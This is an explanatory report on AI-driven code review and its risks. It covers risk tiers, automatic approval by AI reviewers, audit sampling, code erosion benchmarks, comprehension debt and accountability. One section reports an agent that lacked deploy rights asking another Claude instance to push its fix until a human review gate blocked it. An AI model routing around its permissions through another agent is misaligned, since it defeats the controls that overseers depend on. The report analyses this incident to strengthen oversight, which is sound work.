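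In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain that by October a classifier was assigning each change to a tier that required approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. But an author who gave the agent a wrong instruction is unlikely to notice the mistake in review, so if nobody else reviews the change, the error may get through as if no person had checked it.

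A required approval may also involve only a brief review. Wu told the publisher O'Reilly that for most pull requests, the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and poor design and assumes that the code works. The author is expected to understand every line and is responsible for any later bugs.

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. Revert counts also leave out faults that the team repairs with a new change or handles by switching off the affected feature. As a sensible safeguard, the team tracks how much human time each change takes, and if reverts or incidents rise, it concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing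 to repairing.

### How an AI reviewer earns trust

New review agents at Anthropic start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which a person has to approve their comments. Clinton doesn't say how many correct reviews an agent needs before shadow mode ends.

The Claude Code team took more than six months to reach its current arrangement. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped requiring human approval for certain files once Claude's review was catching 100% of the issues in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases that later versions of the reviewer have to catch.

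A perfect record is less reassuring if it covers few faults. Suppose an AI reviewer catches all 20 of the issues that people found in a set of files. A reviewer that misses 14% of such issues would still have about a 5% chance of doing this:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record also includes only faults that somebody found. If people and the AI both missed a wrong tax number during the trial, the error would not count against the AI, and the files would still move to automatic approval. Adding later incidents to the test cases matters because they can reveal weaknesses that the trial missed.

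Meta also puts the agents that write code through a trial. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that can approve and merge changes without a person. Many of these changes come from an AI tool that follows a separate set of instructions for each kind of job, such as deleting unused code. Before RADAR will merge changes made with a set of instructions, that set must go 60 days without causing an incident and have a low revert rate and few rejections by people. Meta then limits how many of the set's changes can be merged each day, from 10 to 2,000 depending on its record. Without the limit, a fault in the instructions could spread through thousands of changes before anyone noticed.

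Trust in one model may not carry over to the next. The Claude Code team runs its test cases on each new model before using it for review. These cases can show whether the new model still catches known faults, but not whether it will do something that no earlier model has done.

### Logged reasons and a reread sample

Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it. Bashi AI lacked this information, as nobody had noted which approvals were the agents' own decisions. A model's stated reasoning may not be what determined its verdict, but people can still search it. If someone discovers that the reviewer gave "only the wording changed" as its reason for approving a harmful change, the team can look for other approvals with the same reason.

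People at Anthropic then reread a sample of the approved changes, weighted towards riskier code. Suppose a company rereads a share *s* of its automated approvals, a reader who sees a faulty change spots the fault with probability *q*, and there are *k* faulty changes. The chance that any particular one is both reread and recognized is *sq*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − sq)ᵏ

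If people reread 5% of the approvals and spot half of the faults they see, and there are 20 faulty changes, the result is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰ = 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

This is the chance of finding at least one fault. On average, such a sample would find half a fault out of 20. The chance of finding at least one reaches 95% only when there are 119 faulty changes. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular fault, and the code may already be in use by the time the fault is found. It is better for detecting when a reviewer keeps making the same kind of mistake.

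Weighting the sample toward riskier changes can help a lot. Suppose a company has time to reread 50 of 1,000 automatically approved changes. It could reread 40 of the 200 it considers riskier and 10 of the other 800.

| Where the 20 faulty changes are | Chance of finding one, even sample | Chance of finding one, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12 among the riskier 200, 8 among the rest | 40% | 73% |
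| All 20 among the rest | 40% | 12% |

If the company has misjudged which changes are risky, the weighted sample does worse than an even one. Some of the rereading should therefore cover changes that everyone considers safe, which is one of the few ways to discover that the tiers are wrong.

When there are many changes, reviewing even a small sample takes many people. Osmani and colleagues report that the number of changes going into Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. If AI approved all 30,000 and people reviewed a 5% sample, they would have 1,500 changes to read each day. At 45 minutes each, that would take more than 1,100 hours, or about 140 people working full-time.

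Another company's model could do some of this rereading. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. These figures come from one developer's own logs, not a random sample, but they suggest that a first AI review can miss many serious bugs.

### Intercom's automatic approvals

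Clinton points out that Anthropic is not alone, citing Intercom, a customer service software company. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026) says that agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that AI approves over 19% with no human reviewer.

Separate agents check, among other things, whether the description of the problem is clear, whether the code does what the description says, and whether the logic is correct. The system does not approve large changes and prompts the author to split them up. Any engineer can request a human review, and whoever ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to withdraw it.

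Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert none of those that AI approved. This is limited evidence that AI approval works, because Intercom reverts only 0.53% of its AI-written backend code, the code that runs on its servers. At that rate, 100 changes would have a 59% chance of producing no reverts.

The company also reports that it reverts human-written backend code about ten times as often, at 5.39%. This comparison groups changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and people may also write the harder changes. To judge automatic approval, Intercom would have to compare similar AI-written changes, some approved by people and some by AI.

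At Intercom, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This happened during a nine-month drive to improve productivity across the whole engineering organization, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the 19%.

Other companies have since made automatic approval easier to adopt. When Anthropic launched its review service in March, it described approving pull requests as "still a human call." By November it offered a separate tool that lets Claude approve changes where a team permits it. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' pull requests. *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (2026), by the developer ryanvale, reports that GitHub added a similar option, off by default,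 for its Copilot reviewer in September.

### An agent that asked another agent to push its fix

Rules about approval work only if agents can't get around them. Anthropic gives each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its job requires. The agent that responds to alerts has permission only to read the running system's logs, write new documents and post in company channels.

A Claude agent that couldn't deploy a repair asked another Claude instance to push it, but a human review gate stopped the change. The agent needed no new permission to ask, because its permission to post in company channels also let it post to other agents.

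In effect, the response agent could do whatever it could persuade the other instance to do, so Clinton counts access to other agents as part of an agent's own access. A list of each agent's own permissions would not have shown this. A team would also have to trace which agents can send requests to which others, and what those agents can do.

The gate worked because it restricted an action. An instruction not to deploy repairs would have been weaker, since the agent never tried to deploy anything itself. Clinton advises limiting what an agent can reach and do, rather than relying on its instructions or on assumptions about its abilities. Anthropic now routinely lets agents message each other on Slack, which people also use, and logs every message. Its security team treats agents as a possible insider threat and raises alerts when they misbehave.

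The incident also shows how risk tiers and permissions can interact. If the repair had been in code that Claude may approve without a person, one Claude instance would have requested the change, another would have written it, and others would have reviewed and approved it. Each could have stayed within its permissions with no person involved. Before a team removes human approval from part of its codebase, it should check which agents can cause changes there, including through other agents.

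Separate identities also make the records more reliable. At Bashi AI, agents submitted approvals through Manji's account, so their decisions looked the same as Manji's on GitHub. If an agent has its own account, its approvals can't be mistaken for a person's, and a rule that requires a person's approval can exclude them.

### Risk tiers or approval for everything

The alternative to risk tiers is to require a person to approve every change. In proposition 17 of their untested theory, Agarwal and colleagues predict that this requirement would lengthen the time changes wait, and that requiring a person's approval only for important changes would shorten it.

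Reports from companies support the first half. At Meta, the median review time for changes that went through RADAR was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) describes a bot that assesses the risk of pull requests at Duolingo, where the time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12. However, RADAR handles simpler changes, which would probably have been quicker to review anyway, and Duolingo also trained its engineers to use AI.

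Speed doesn't settle which policy catches more faults. Risk tiers catch more if

f × q₁ > q₂

Here *f* is the share of all faults in the changes sent to people, *q₁* is the chance that a careful reader spots a fault, and *q₂* is the chance that a hurried reader does. If the 17 changes that the team of five reads carefully contain 60% of the faults, and careful readers spot half of those, people will catch 30% of all faults. A blanket rule is better if reviewers with 16 minutes per change catch more than 30%. Risk tiers look better if the comparison counts harm instead of faults, because they direct attention to code where a fault would be serious. Neither Meta nor Intercom reports these probabilities.

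The main advantage of a blanket rule is that no change can end up in the wrong tier. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a person has read the code. Every change at Bashi AI had an approval, yet for 27% of them the only valid approval came from an agent.

### Who sets the tier

Some companies set fixed rules for which changes a person must approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes the tool that lets Claude approve pull requests. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the codebase and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the tool uses the strictest. It reads the policy from the main version of the codebase, so a pull request can't weaken the rules for its own approval. A pull request could still weaken the rules for later changes, so changes to the policy file should require the strictest level of approval. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review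 loop* instead leaves the decision about human approval to the technical lead.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes rules that set how many AI agents review a change, based mainly on its size. The rules don't determine whether a person must review it. A change of up to ten lines gets two agents, one of up to 100 lines gets four, and anything larger gets at least seven. Changes to security-related files always get the full set. Fixed rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they don't account for what a change does. The two-dozen-line invoice change would probably get four agents.

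Meta uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely a change is to cause an incident. By default, Meta automatically merges an AI tool's change only if it scores among the safest 20%, or the safest half if the tool has a good record. A language model must then classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Some code is excluded from automatic merging whatever its score, including code covered by US rules on financial reporting.

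RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate. But the system is designed to select safe changes, so much of this difference would exist even if its reviews caught nothing. At one setting, the risk score flags 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes are then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the others:

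(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

The tier can also depend on the change's author. After AI agents caused outages in Amazon's retail organization, the organization began requiring senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. An experienced person then reviews changes whose authors may not recognize an agent's mistakes. However, the rule doesn't cover dangerous changes by senior engineers, and it adds routine changes to the workload of those engineers, who have the least time to spare.

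### When a low-risk change has serious effects

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies misclassification as a potentially critical weakness of sending changes to different levels of review. If the system labels a dangerous change as safe, that change may skip the checks that would have caught the danger. At the setting above, the risk score flags 10% of changes at Meta but misses 40% of those that cause incidents. RADAR's stricter limits and later checks should stop some of the missed changes, but a person may never see the rest.

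The size of a change is a particularly unreliable guide. During testing, Intercom's reviewer objected to a one-line change to on-screen text. Engineers assumed this was a false alarm until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase. The one-line change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic looked routine too. Cloudflare's system normally skips files labeled as generated by a program, but it reviews those that change the structure of a database, because they often carry that label and can do serious damage.

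Most of these systems would classify the invoice change as safe because it is small, does what its description says, and passes its tests. A rule that sends all billing code to a person would catch the change, but that person would need to know that some accounts cover several companies to spot the problem.

A company can add checks that apply to every tier. Anthropic tests for rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and these tests trigger additional manual reviews. The shop could require that no invoice ever show another company's tax number. That would also protect against later changes that break the rule, but somebody has to think of the rule first.

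Other measures limit the damage after a mistake. Meta waits before merging an automatically approved change, so that a person can still reject it. The Claude Code team releases new features to Anthropic's employees first and can switch them off quickly. These measures work best when a fault is easy to notice and undo. A wrong tax number may go unnoticed until the shop has sent the invoices and a customer's accountant finds it.

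## What builds up when agents work on earlier agents' code

While a wrong tax number goes unnoticed, other agents keep building on the code that produces it. An agent usually starts a task with no memory of earlier ones and learns how the system works by reading the codebase. Reusing the code it finds is usually good practice, because writing a second function for the same job adds code to maintain. But code rarely shows which choices were deliberate, so an agent can easily mistake a guess for a decision and build on it.

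### One assumption and three later changes

The invoice code assumes that every account belongs to one company. Suppose that agents make three more changes over the following year.

In March, an agent writes the annual tax report mentioned earlier, which reuses the invoice code's lookup and adds up all of an account's purchases under one tax number. In June, someone asks an agent to tidy the customer records. The agent keeps one tax number per account, deletes the others as duplicates, and adds a database rule that rejects a second number. In September, an agent builds a connection that sends purchases to customers' own accounting software and has room for only one tax number per account.

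| When someone notices | What the shop has to do | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| In the design | Change one sentence | Minutes |
| After the invoice change | Correct the lookup and its test, and reissue the wrong invoices | A day or two |
| After the tax report | Also correct the report and warn customers who relied on it | A week |
| After the database change | Also remove the rule and ask customers for the deleted numbers | Several weeks |
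| After the accounting connection | Also change a data format that other companies' programs expect | Months |

The effort figures are illustrative guesses. Agents would shorten the coding at every stage, but they can't do much to speed up customers' replies or other companies' software updates.

The mistake also becomes harder to recognize. By September, four parts of the system, their tests and a database rule are all written as if an account has one company. If an engineer then submitted a fix, a reviewing agent that compared it with the rest of the codebase might report it as a bug.

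### OpenAI's Friday clean-ups

The OpenAI team that had Codex write an entire product ran into this problem within months. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones". At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up by hand, but they couldn't keep up as the codebase grew.

The team then wrote "golden principles" and stored them with the code. For example, agents must use shared helper functions instead of writing their own, and must check the form of incoming data instead of building on a guess about it. Codex regularly scans for violations in the background, updates a quality grade for each part of the product and opens small pull requests with repairs. An engineer can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

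Documentation needed the same treatment. The team's original single long instruction file filled up with outdated rules that agents couldn't tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a short guide to more detailed documents, and an agent now looks for documents that no longer match the code.

Lopopolo gives no measurements of the code's quality before and after these changes. These two principles would do little about the wrong tax numbers. A rule about shared helpers would leave the shop with one faulty lookup to correct instead of several, but would also direct every new feature to that lookup. A data check would accept another company's tax number if it had the right number of digits.

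### Agents extending their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps, to measure this kind of decline. At each step, the agent receives new requirements and its own code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, then adds other programming languages and searches based on code structure. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into its first version has to rewrite much of it later.

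The researchers tracked two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = independent paths through it × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions

For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 160. If all the other functions are simple and have a combined mass of 40, erosion is 160/200, or 0.8.

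Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end. In one run, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps because Claude Opus 4.7 gave each of seven options its own pair of near-identical branches instead of writing one helper for all seven. Telling agents to avoid such habits made the first versions cleaner, but the code generally deteriorated at about the same rate afterwards. Orlanski, writing separately about an earlier round of tests, called agents "exceptionally lazy" about extending their programs because they didn't restructure the code when they should have.

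For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of them, so human-led projects deteriorate too. They also found that agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step as these projects did per sampled commit. That comparison is less fair, because a step adds a whole feature and a commit may change only a few lines.

Newer models write tidier code. The table combines the human averages with current results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. A step counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that step and every earlier step.

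| Model and effort setting | Steps solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Open-source projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

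At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human-led project, though the code's complexity remains more concentrated. That setting costs three to four times as much per step, and a company that chooses the cheaper one may not notice the difference in structure until later. The leaderboard gives averages over all steps, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code still deteriorates as fast.

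### What happens to agents' code after the merge

In real projects, later changes sometimes link to the agent-written pull request they build on or repair. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, searched for such links to the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev's smaller set. They found 2,010 links to 1,412 of the pull requests (4.2%). Only 88 links came from agents, and 84 of those pointed to the same agent's earlier work.

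The researchers then read all 88 of these links and a sample of 125 made by people. Agents mostly linked to an earlier change because they were fixing, reverting or retiring it (68%). People were mostly adding to the agent's work or using it as context (59%). However, many of the human links came from changes made with AI help. The paper gives both 43.4% and 56.6% as the share.

Pull requests with links had a median of two commits and two comments, while those without links had a median of one commit and no comments. Median review time was 1.3 hours with links and about six minutes without, although the mean was about 32 hours for both groups. Bigger or more troublesome changes probably attract both links and discussion, so the links may not have caused the extra work. Counting links also misses the most worrying kind of reuse, because an agent that copies a faulty lookup has no reason to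 link to the pull request that introduced it.

Another approach is to track individual lines of code. The analytics company GitClear had reported that code was being revised sooner as AI assistants spread, which raised the concern that AI-written code is disposable. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this concern on 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects. The study followed each line until somebody changed it or 2025 ended, and compared agents' lines with people's in the same projects.

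Agents' lines were changed at 0.83 times the rate of people's when every pull request counted equally. With every line weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer significant. Bug fixes made up similar shares of the commits that changed the lines (35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's).

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the comparison in 88 ways to check how much such results depend on method. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, almost never appeared to be changed sooner than people's code. Devin works more independently, and its code was changed sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. That number fell to three, about as many as chance alone would produce, after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to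 change together.

This is good evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but lines can also last because nobody has noticed they are wrong. The shop's faulty lookup, for example, would count as surviving code.

The evidence on defects is less settled. The second paper describes a study by Xia and Miller of 182 projects over a year. In that study, agents' code was replaced about as often as people's code but received bug fixes at 1.49 times the rate. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the study's design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they identified fixes.

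In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects and found 484,366 new issues. Most (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

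Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, for issues more than nine months old. This suggests that projects remove most issues early or not at all, although the older commits came from different tools and projects. Some issues may also have disappeared because someone deleted the code around them. The researchers did not compare these commits with human-written ones. In a manual check, about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms.

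### Reviewers who know what already exists

Reviewers can stop some duplication by pointing out code that the author overlooked. One reviewer's whole comment on an agent's pull request was "Use rootedParentOf util function", referring to a function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how common such comments are. A program extracted file and function names from 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects, then looked them up in the codebase as it was before the change.

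About 6.5% of the comments named something outside the change. Looking up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size produced matches for only 1.1% to 1.4%, so coincidence explains few of the matches. However, the program found only about 59% of the real references in a checked sample of comments on agents' code.

For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35, which would raise a 6.5% chance to about 8.6%. Most of the rise was between small and medium-sized projects. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the study doesn't establish that agents are worse than people at finding existing code. It does suggest that reviewers of larger codebases rely more on knowledge that isn't in the diff, and they will have less of that knowledge if they have only skimmed what agents added before.

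### Comprehension debt

People also make most of the later modifications to agents' code, by every counting method Rahman, Begoug and Shihab used. People therefore run into comprehension debt whenever they have to change code they don't understand. Propositions 11 to 15 of an untested theory by Agarwal and colleagues describe how this debt grows.

Proposition 15 is that comprehension debt grows when reviews are shallow or when nobody can explain the code's purpose. The debt makes the code harder to maintain and future reviews less effective. It also weakens the team's sense of ownership and its ability to pass on knowledge.

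Two other propositions concern reviewers' general skill. Proposition 12 is that people who skim changes get less practice at finding problems, so they improve more slowly. Proposition 13 is that reviewing also depends on being able to code, an ability that declines when engineers write less code and get poor feedback on it. Proposition 14 is that careful review helps a team share ownership and teaches its junior members, while automated review undermines both. One engineer said, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it".

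Proposition 11 predicts that concentrating on intent and architecture adds to comprehension debt even when the review is careful. The engineers would know what the system is supposed to do but not how it does it. One engineer wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." The prediction is a problem for companies that want people to check designs instead of code.

Together these claims form a loop, because skimming this month's change leaves the reviewer less prepared for next month's, which will touch the same code. Suppose a careful review takes 45 minutes for someone who knows the surrounding code and 60 minutes for someone who doesn't. A reviewer with 16 minutes has 36% of the time needed in the first case and 27% in the second.

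The loop is plausible, but no published study seems to have followed reviewers long enough to test it. Yu and colleagues followed individual reviewers for at most seven months and did not measure whether they became worse at finding faults. Proposition 10 of the theory also predicts an opposing effect, in which AI assistance makes reviewers more capable, for example by taking over routine checks.

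### Experiments on learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on programmers' learning, a randomized trial with 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

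The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper reports as 17%, and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest for debugging questions, probably because the other group ran into more errors and had to fix them. It was smallest for reading code, the skill closest to review.

Within the AI group, results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
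|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

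These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the trial proves, as some readers concluded, that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial is much narrower than that claim, since it tested under an hour's work with one unfamiliar library. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat does, but they did not test any agents.

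Other trials found both gains and losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

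None of these experiments measured what engineers know about a codebase after months of approving agents' changes. But people fairly consistently learned more when they used AI to understand something than when they used it to get the work done. Companies mostly adopt coding agents to get work done.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the code

One reply is that nobody has ever fully understood a large software system. Engineers have long worked on code written by people who had left, and an AI system can now explain any part of it in seconds.

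The first half of the reply is true, but understanding individual parts still mattered. Farrag cites a 2016 study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, which found more defects after release in parts of a system where more of the reviewers lacked expertise in that part. An earlier study by Bosu and colleagues found that the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose during their first year. Both studies predate coding agents. They suggest that software didn't need anyone who knew all of it, but did worse when reviewers didn't know the part they were checking.

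People who asked for explanations did well in the trials, so explanations on demand have better support than critics sometimes acknowledge. But those people were working on a task and knew they had questions. An engineer reviewing a tidy invoice change may not realize there is anything to ask.

An agent can also explain only what it has access to. Lopopolo notes that for Codex, knowledge in chat threads or people's heads effectively doesn't exist, so the OpenAI team keeps its plans and records of decisions in the repository. These records should make explanations much better when somebody made a decision and wrote down the reason, but they wouldn't help with the invoices. An engineer who asked why the database allows only one tax number per account would probably get an accurate description of the rule and a list of the features that depend on it. The answer probably wouldn't mention accounts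 with several companies, because nothing in the repository mentions them.

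## Who answers for the result

If a customer loses a tax refund because its invoices carried another company's number, the shop will want to know who is responsible. That can mean who approved the change, who should be able to explain why the code works as it does, or who has to repair it and deal with the wrong invoices. It can also mean who is legally liable, which means that a court can make them pay compensation or, in rare cases, punish them.

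When people wrote code by hand, the author could usually explain a change and was the obvious person to repair it. An AI agent can write the change, but nobody can sue it or hold it accountable, so somebody else has to take on the author's share of the responsibility.

### One failure and two approvals

Suppose one model plans the invoice change, and an engineer named Ines approves the plan. A second model writes the code. An AI reviewer compares the code with the plan and finds no problems. Another engineer, Tom, reads the AI review, skims the diff and approves the pull request. Four months later, a customer with three companies on one account reports that the tax office has rejected its invoices.

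The records show two approvals, and both engineers followed the process. Ines approved an approach and expected code review to catch mistakes in the details. Tom approved code that matched an approved plan. Each could reasonably assume that the other had checked whose tax number the invoice would show. The AI reviewer's verdict made Tom more confident, although the reviewer had only compared two texts that contained the same mistake.

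Ines can explain what the plan was for, and Tom can explain what the code does. Neither can explain why the number comes from the customer's account, because the planner made that choice. The planner may have given a reason during its session, but the transcript may no longer exist. An engineer who asks a model today will get a new explanation, which may not match the original reason.

The repair falls to whoever is on duty for the billing system, who may never have seen the change. An agent could correct the code within an hour, but a person still has to find the affected invoices, reissue them and contact the customers. If the pull request named no maintainer and the billing team has since been reorganized, this work may wait while people argue about whose job it is.

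The customer's legal claim would normally be against the shop. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, so Ines and Tom are more likely to face consequences from their manager than from a court. The shop could try to recover its losses from the company that sold it the coding agent, but the contract may well limit such claims.

A short note with each approval would have made the gap easier to see. If Ines had written that she had checked the order of work but not the account structure, Tom would have known that nobody had checked it.

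### Whether the named person becomes a scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

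Tom could easily end up in this position. Suppose he reviews ten changes a day, 5% of them are faulty, and his hurried reading catches 30% of the faults. Over 220 working days, the number of faulty changes he approves is

10 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) × 220 = 77

If he read carefully enough to catch half the faults, he would still approve the other 55. So the harm one of them did to a customer is poor evidence that he was careless.

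Seemann expects courts to blame whoever approved a release, and thinks employers will look for a scapegoat too, fairly or not. If a fault only costs its owner money, as when NASA lost the $327.6 million Mars Climate Orbiter, the scapegoat can at worst be fired. If a fault breaks the law, Seemann imagines a judge telling the engineer who approved the release, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." But that is a criminal case, and most harmful software faults are more likely to lead to claims for money against a company.

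The usual reply is that named ownership makes reviewers more careful. An engineer who expects to have to explain a change during an outage has a reason to read it closely. Without a named owner, everyone can assume somebody else checked, as Ines and Tom did. The Claude Code team's rule that authors answer for later bugs follows this reasoning.

This is plausible, but it works only if the named person can act on the worry, which requires enough time, the relevant facts and the freedom to refuse. If Tom had 45 minutes and knew how the accounts worked, it would be fair to ask why he missed the fault. If he had 16 minutes and a plan that a colleague had already approved, putting his name on the change would mainly decide in advance who gets the blame.

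Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. This rule has the same weakness, because the senior engineer didn't write the request and may not know that part of the system. Amazon has disputed parts of the press coverage of the outages that led to the rule, including how much AI was to blame.

### What makes an AI-written change worth reviewing

Reviewers can also refuse to review a change until its author has done more of the work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 respondents what they required before reviewing an AI-written pull request, and what made them postpone or skip one.

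| Required before review | Share | Reason to postpone or skip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks or tests pass | 66.5% | Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Clear description or purpose | 56.9% | Very large change with no clear breakdown | 51.0% |
| Evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% | Changed behaviour without tests | 51.0% |
| Explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% | Unfamiliar code without an explanation | 46.4% |

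Only 19.2% of respondents said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code. The gap between human and AI authors was widest for changes described as reorganizing code without altering what it does. If the automated checks passed, 52.3% would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would do so for an AI. It is hard to prove that the code still behaves the same way, so reviewers partly rely on the author's assurance, and they seem to trust it less when the author is an AI agent.

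Rahman and colleagues call the work that an incomplete submission leaves to others "reviewability debt". It arises when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unsettled. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the reasoning, run missing tests or find someone to maintain the code. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Reviewers face this extra work immediately, whereas comprehension debt builds up in a codebase over months. If they approve the change without doing the missing work, reviewability debt can turn into comprehension debt.

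The researchers inferred this idea from the survey answers and didn't measure how many hours reviewers lose. Respondents may also be less careful or generous in practice than they said. For example, only 12.6% said they would close a newcomer's pull request that appeared to be unedited AI output, while 55.6% said they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it.

When respondents judged newcomers, they gave most weight to professional replies to early feedback (82.4% rated this highly influential) and evidence of testing (81.2%). Only 23.4% rated an active GitHub profile highly influential. Rahman and colleagues argue that people can't easily respond well to feedback unless they understand the change. Good replies are weaker evidence of that understanding now that agents can write them too.

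The paper calls a label saying that AI was used "too weak" on its own. It proposes that each change also carry a record of what the AI generated, what a person revised, which tests ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. Of these, the list of open assumptions is most likely to have helped the shop. If the planner had listed "each account belongs to one company", Ines or Tom might have questioned it. However, the invoice change as submitted had a clear description, passing tests and a small diff, so it would have met most reviewers' requirements.

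### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects have begun to write such expectations down. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the 1,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub that met their criteria and found rules for AI-assisted contributions in 118 of them. In a larger study that followed in September, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies from the top 2,000 projects and 36 other well-known projects and organizations.

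| Share of policies | 118 policies, May | 281 policies, September |
|---|---|---|
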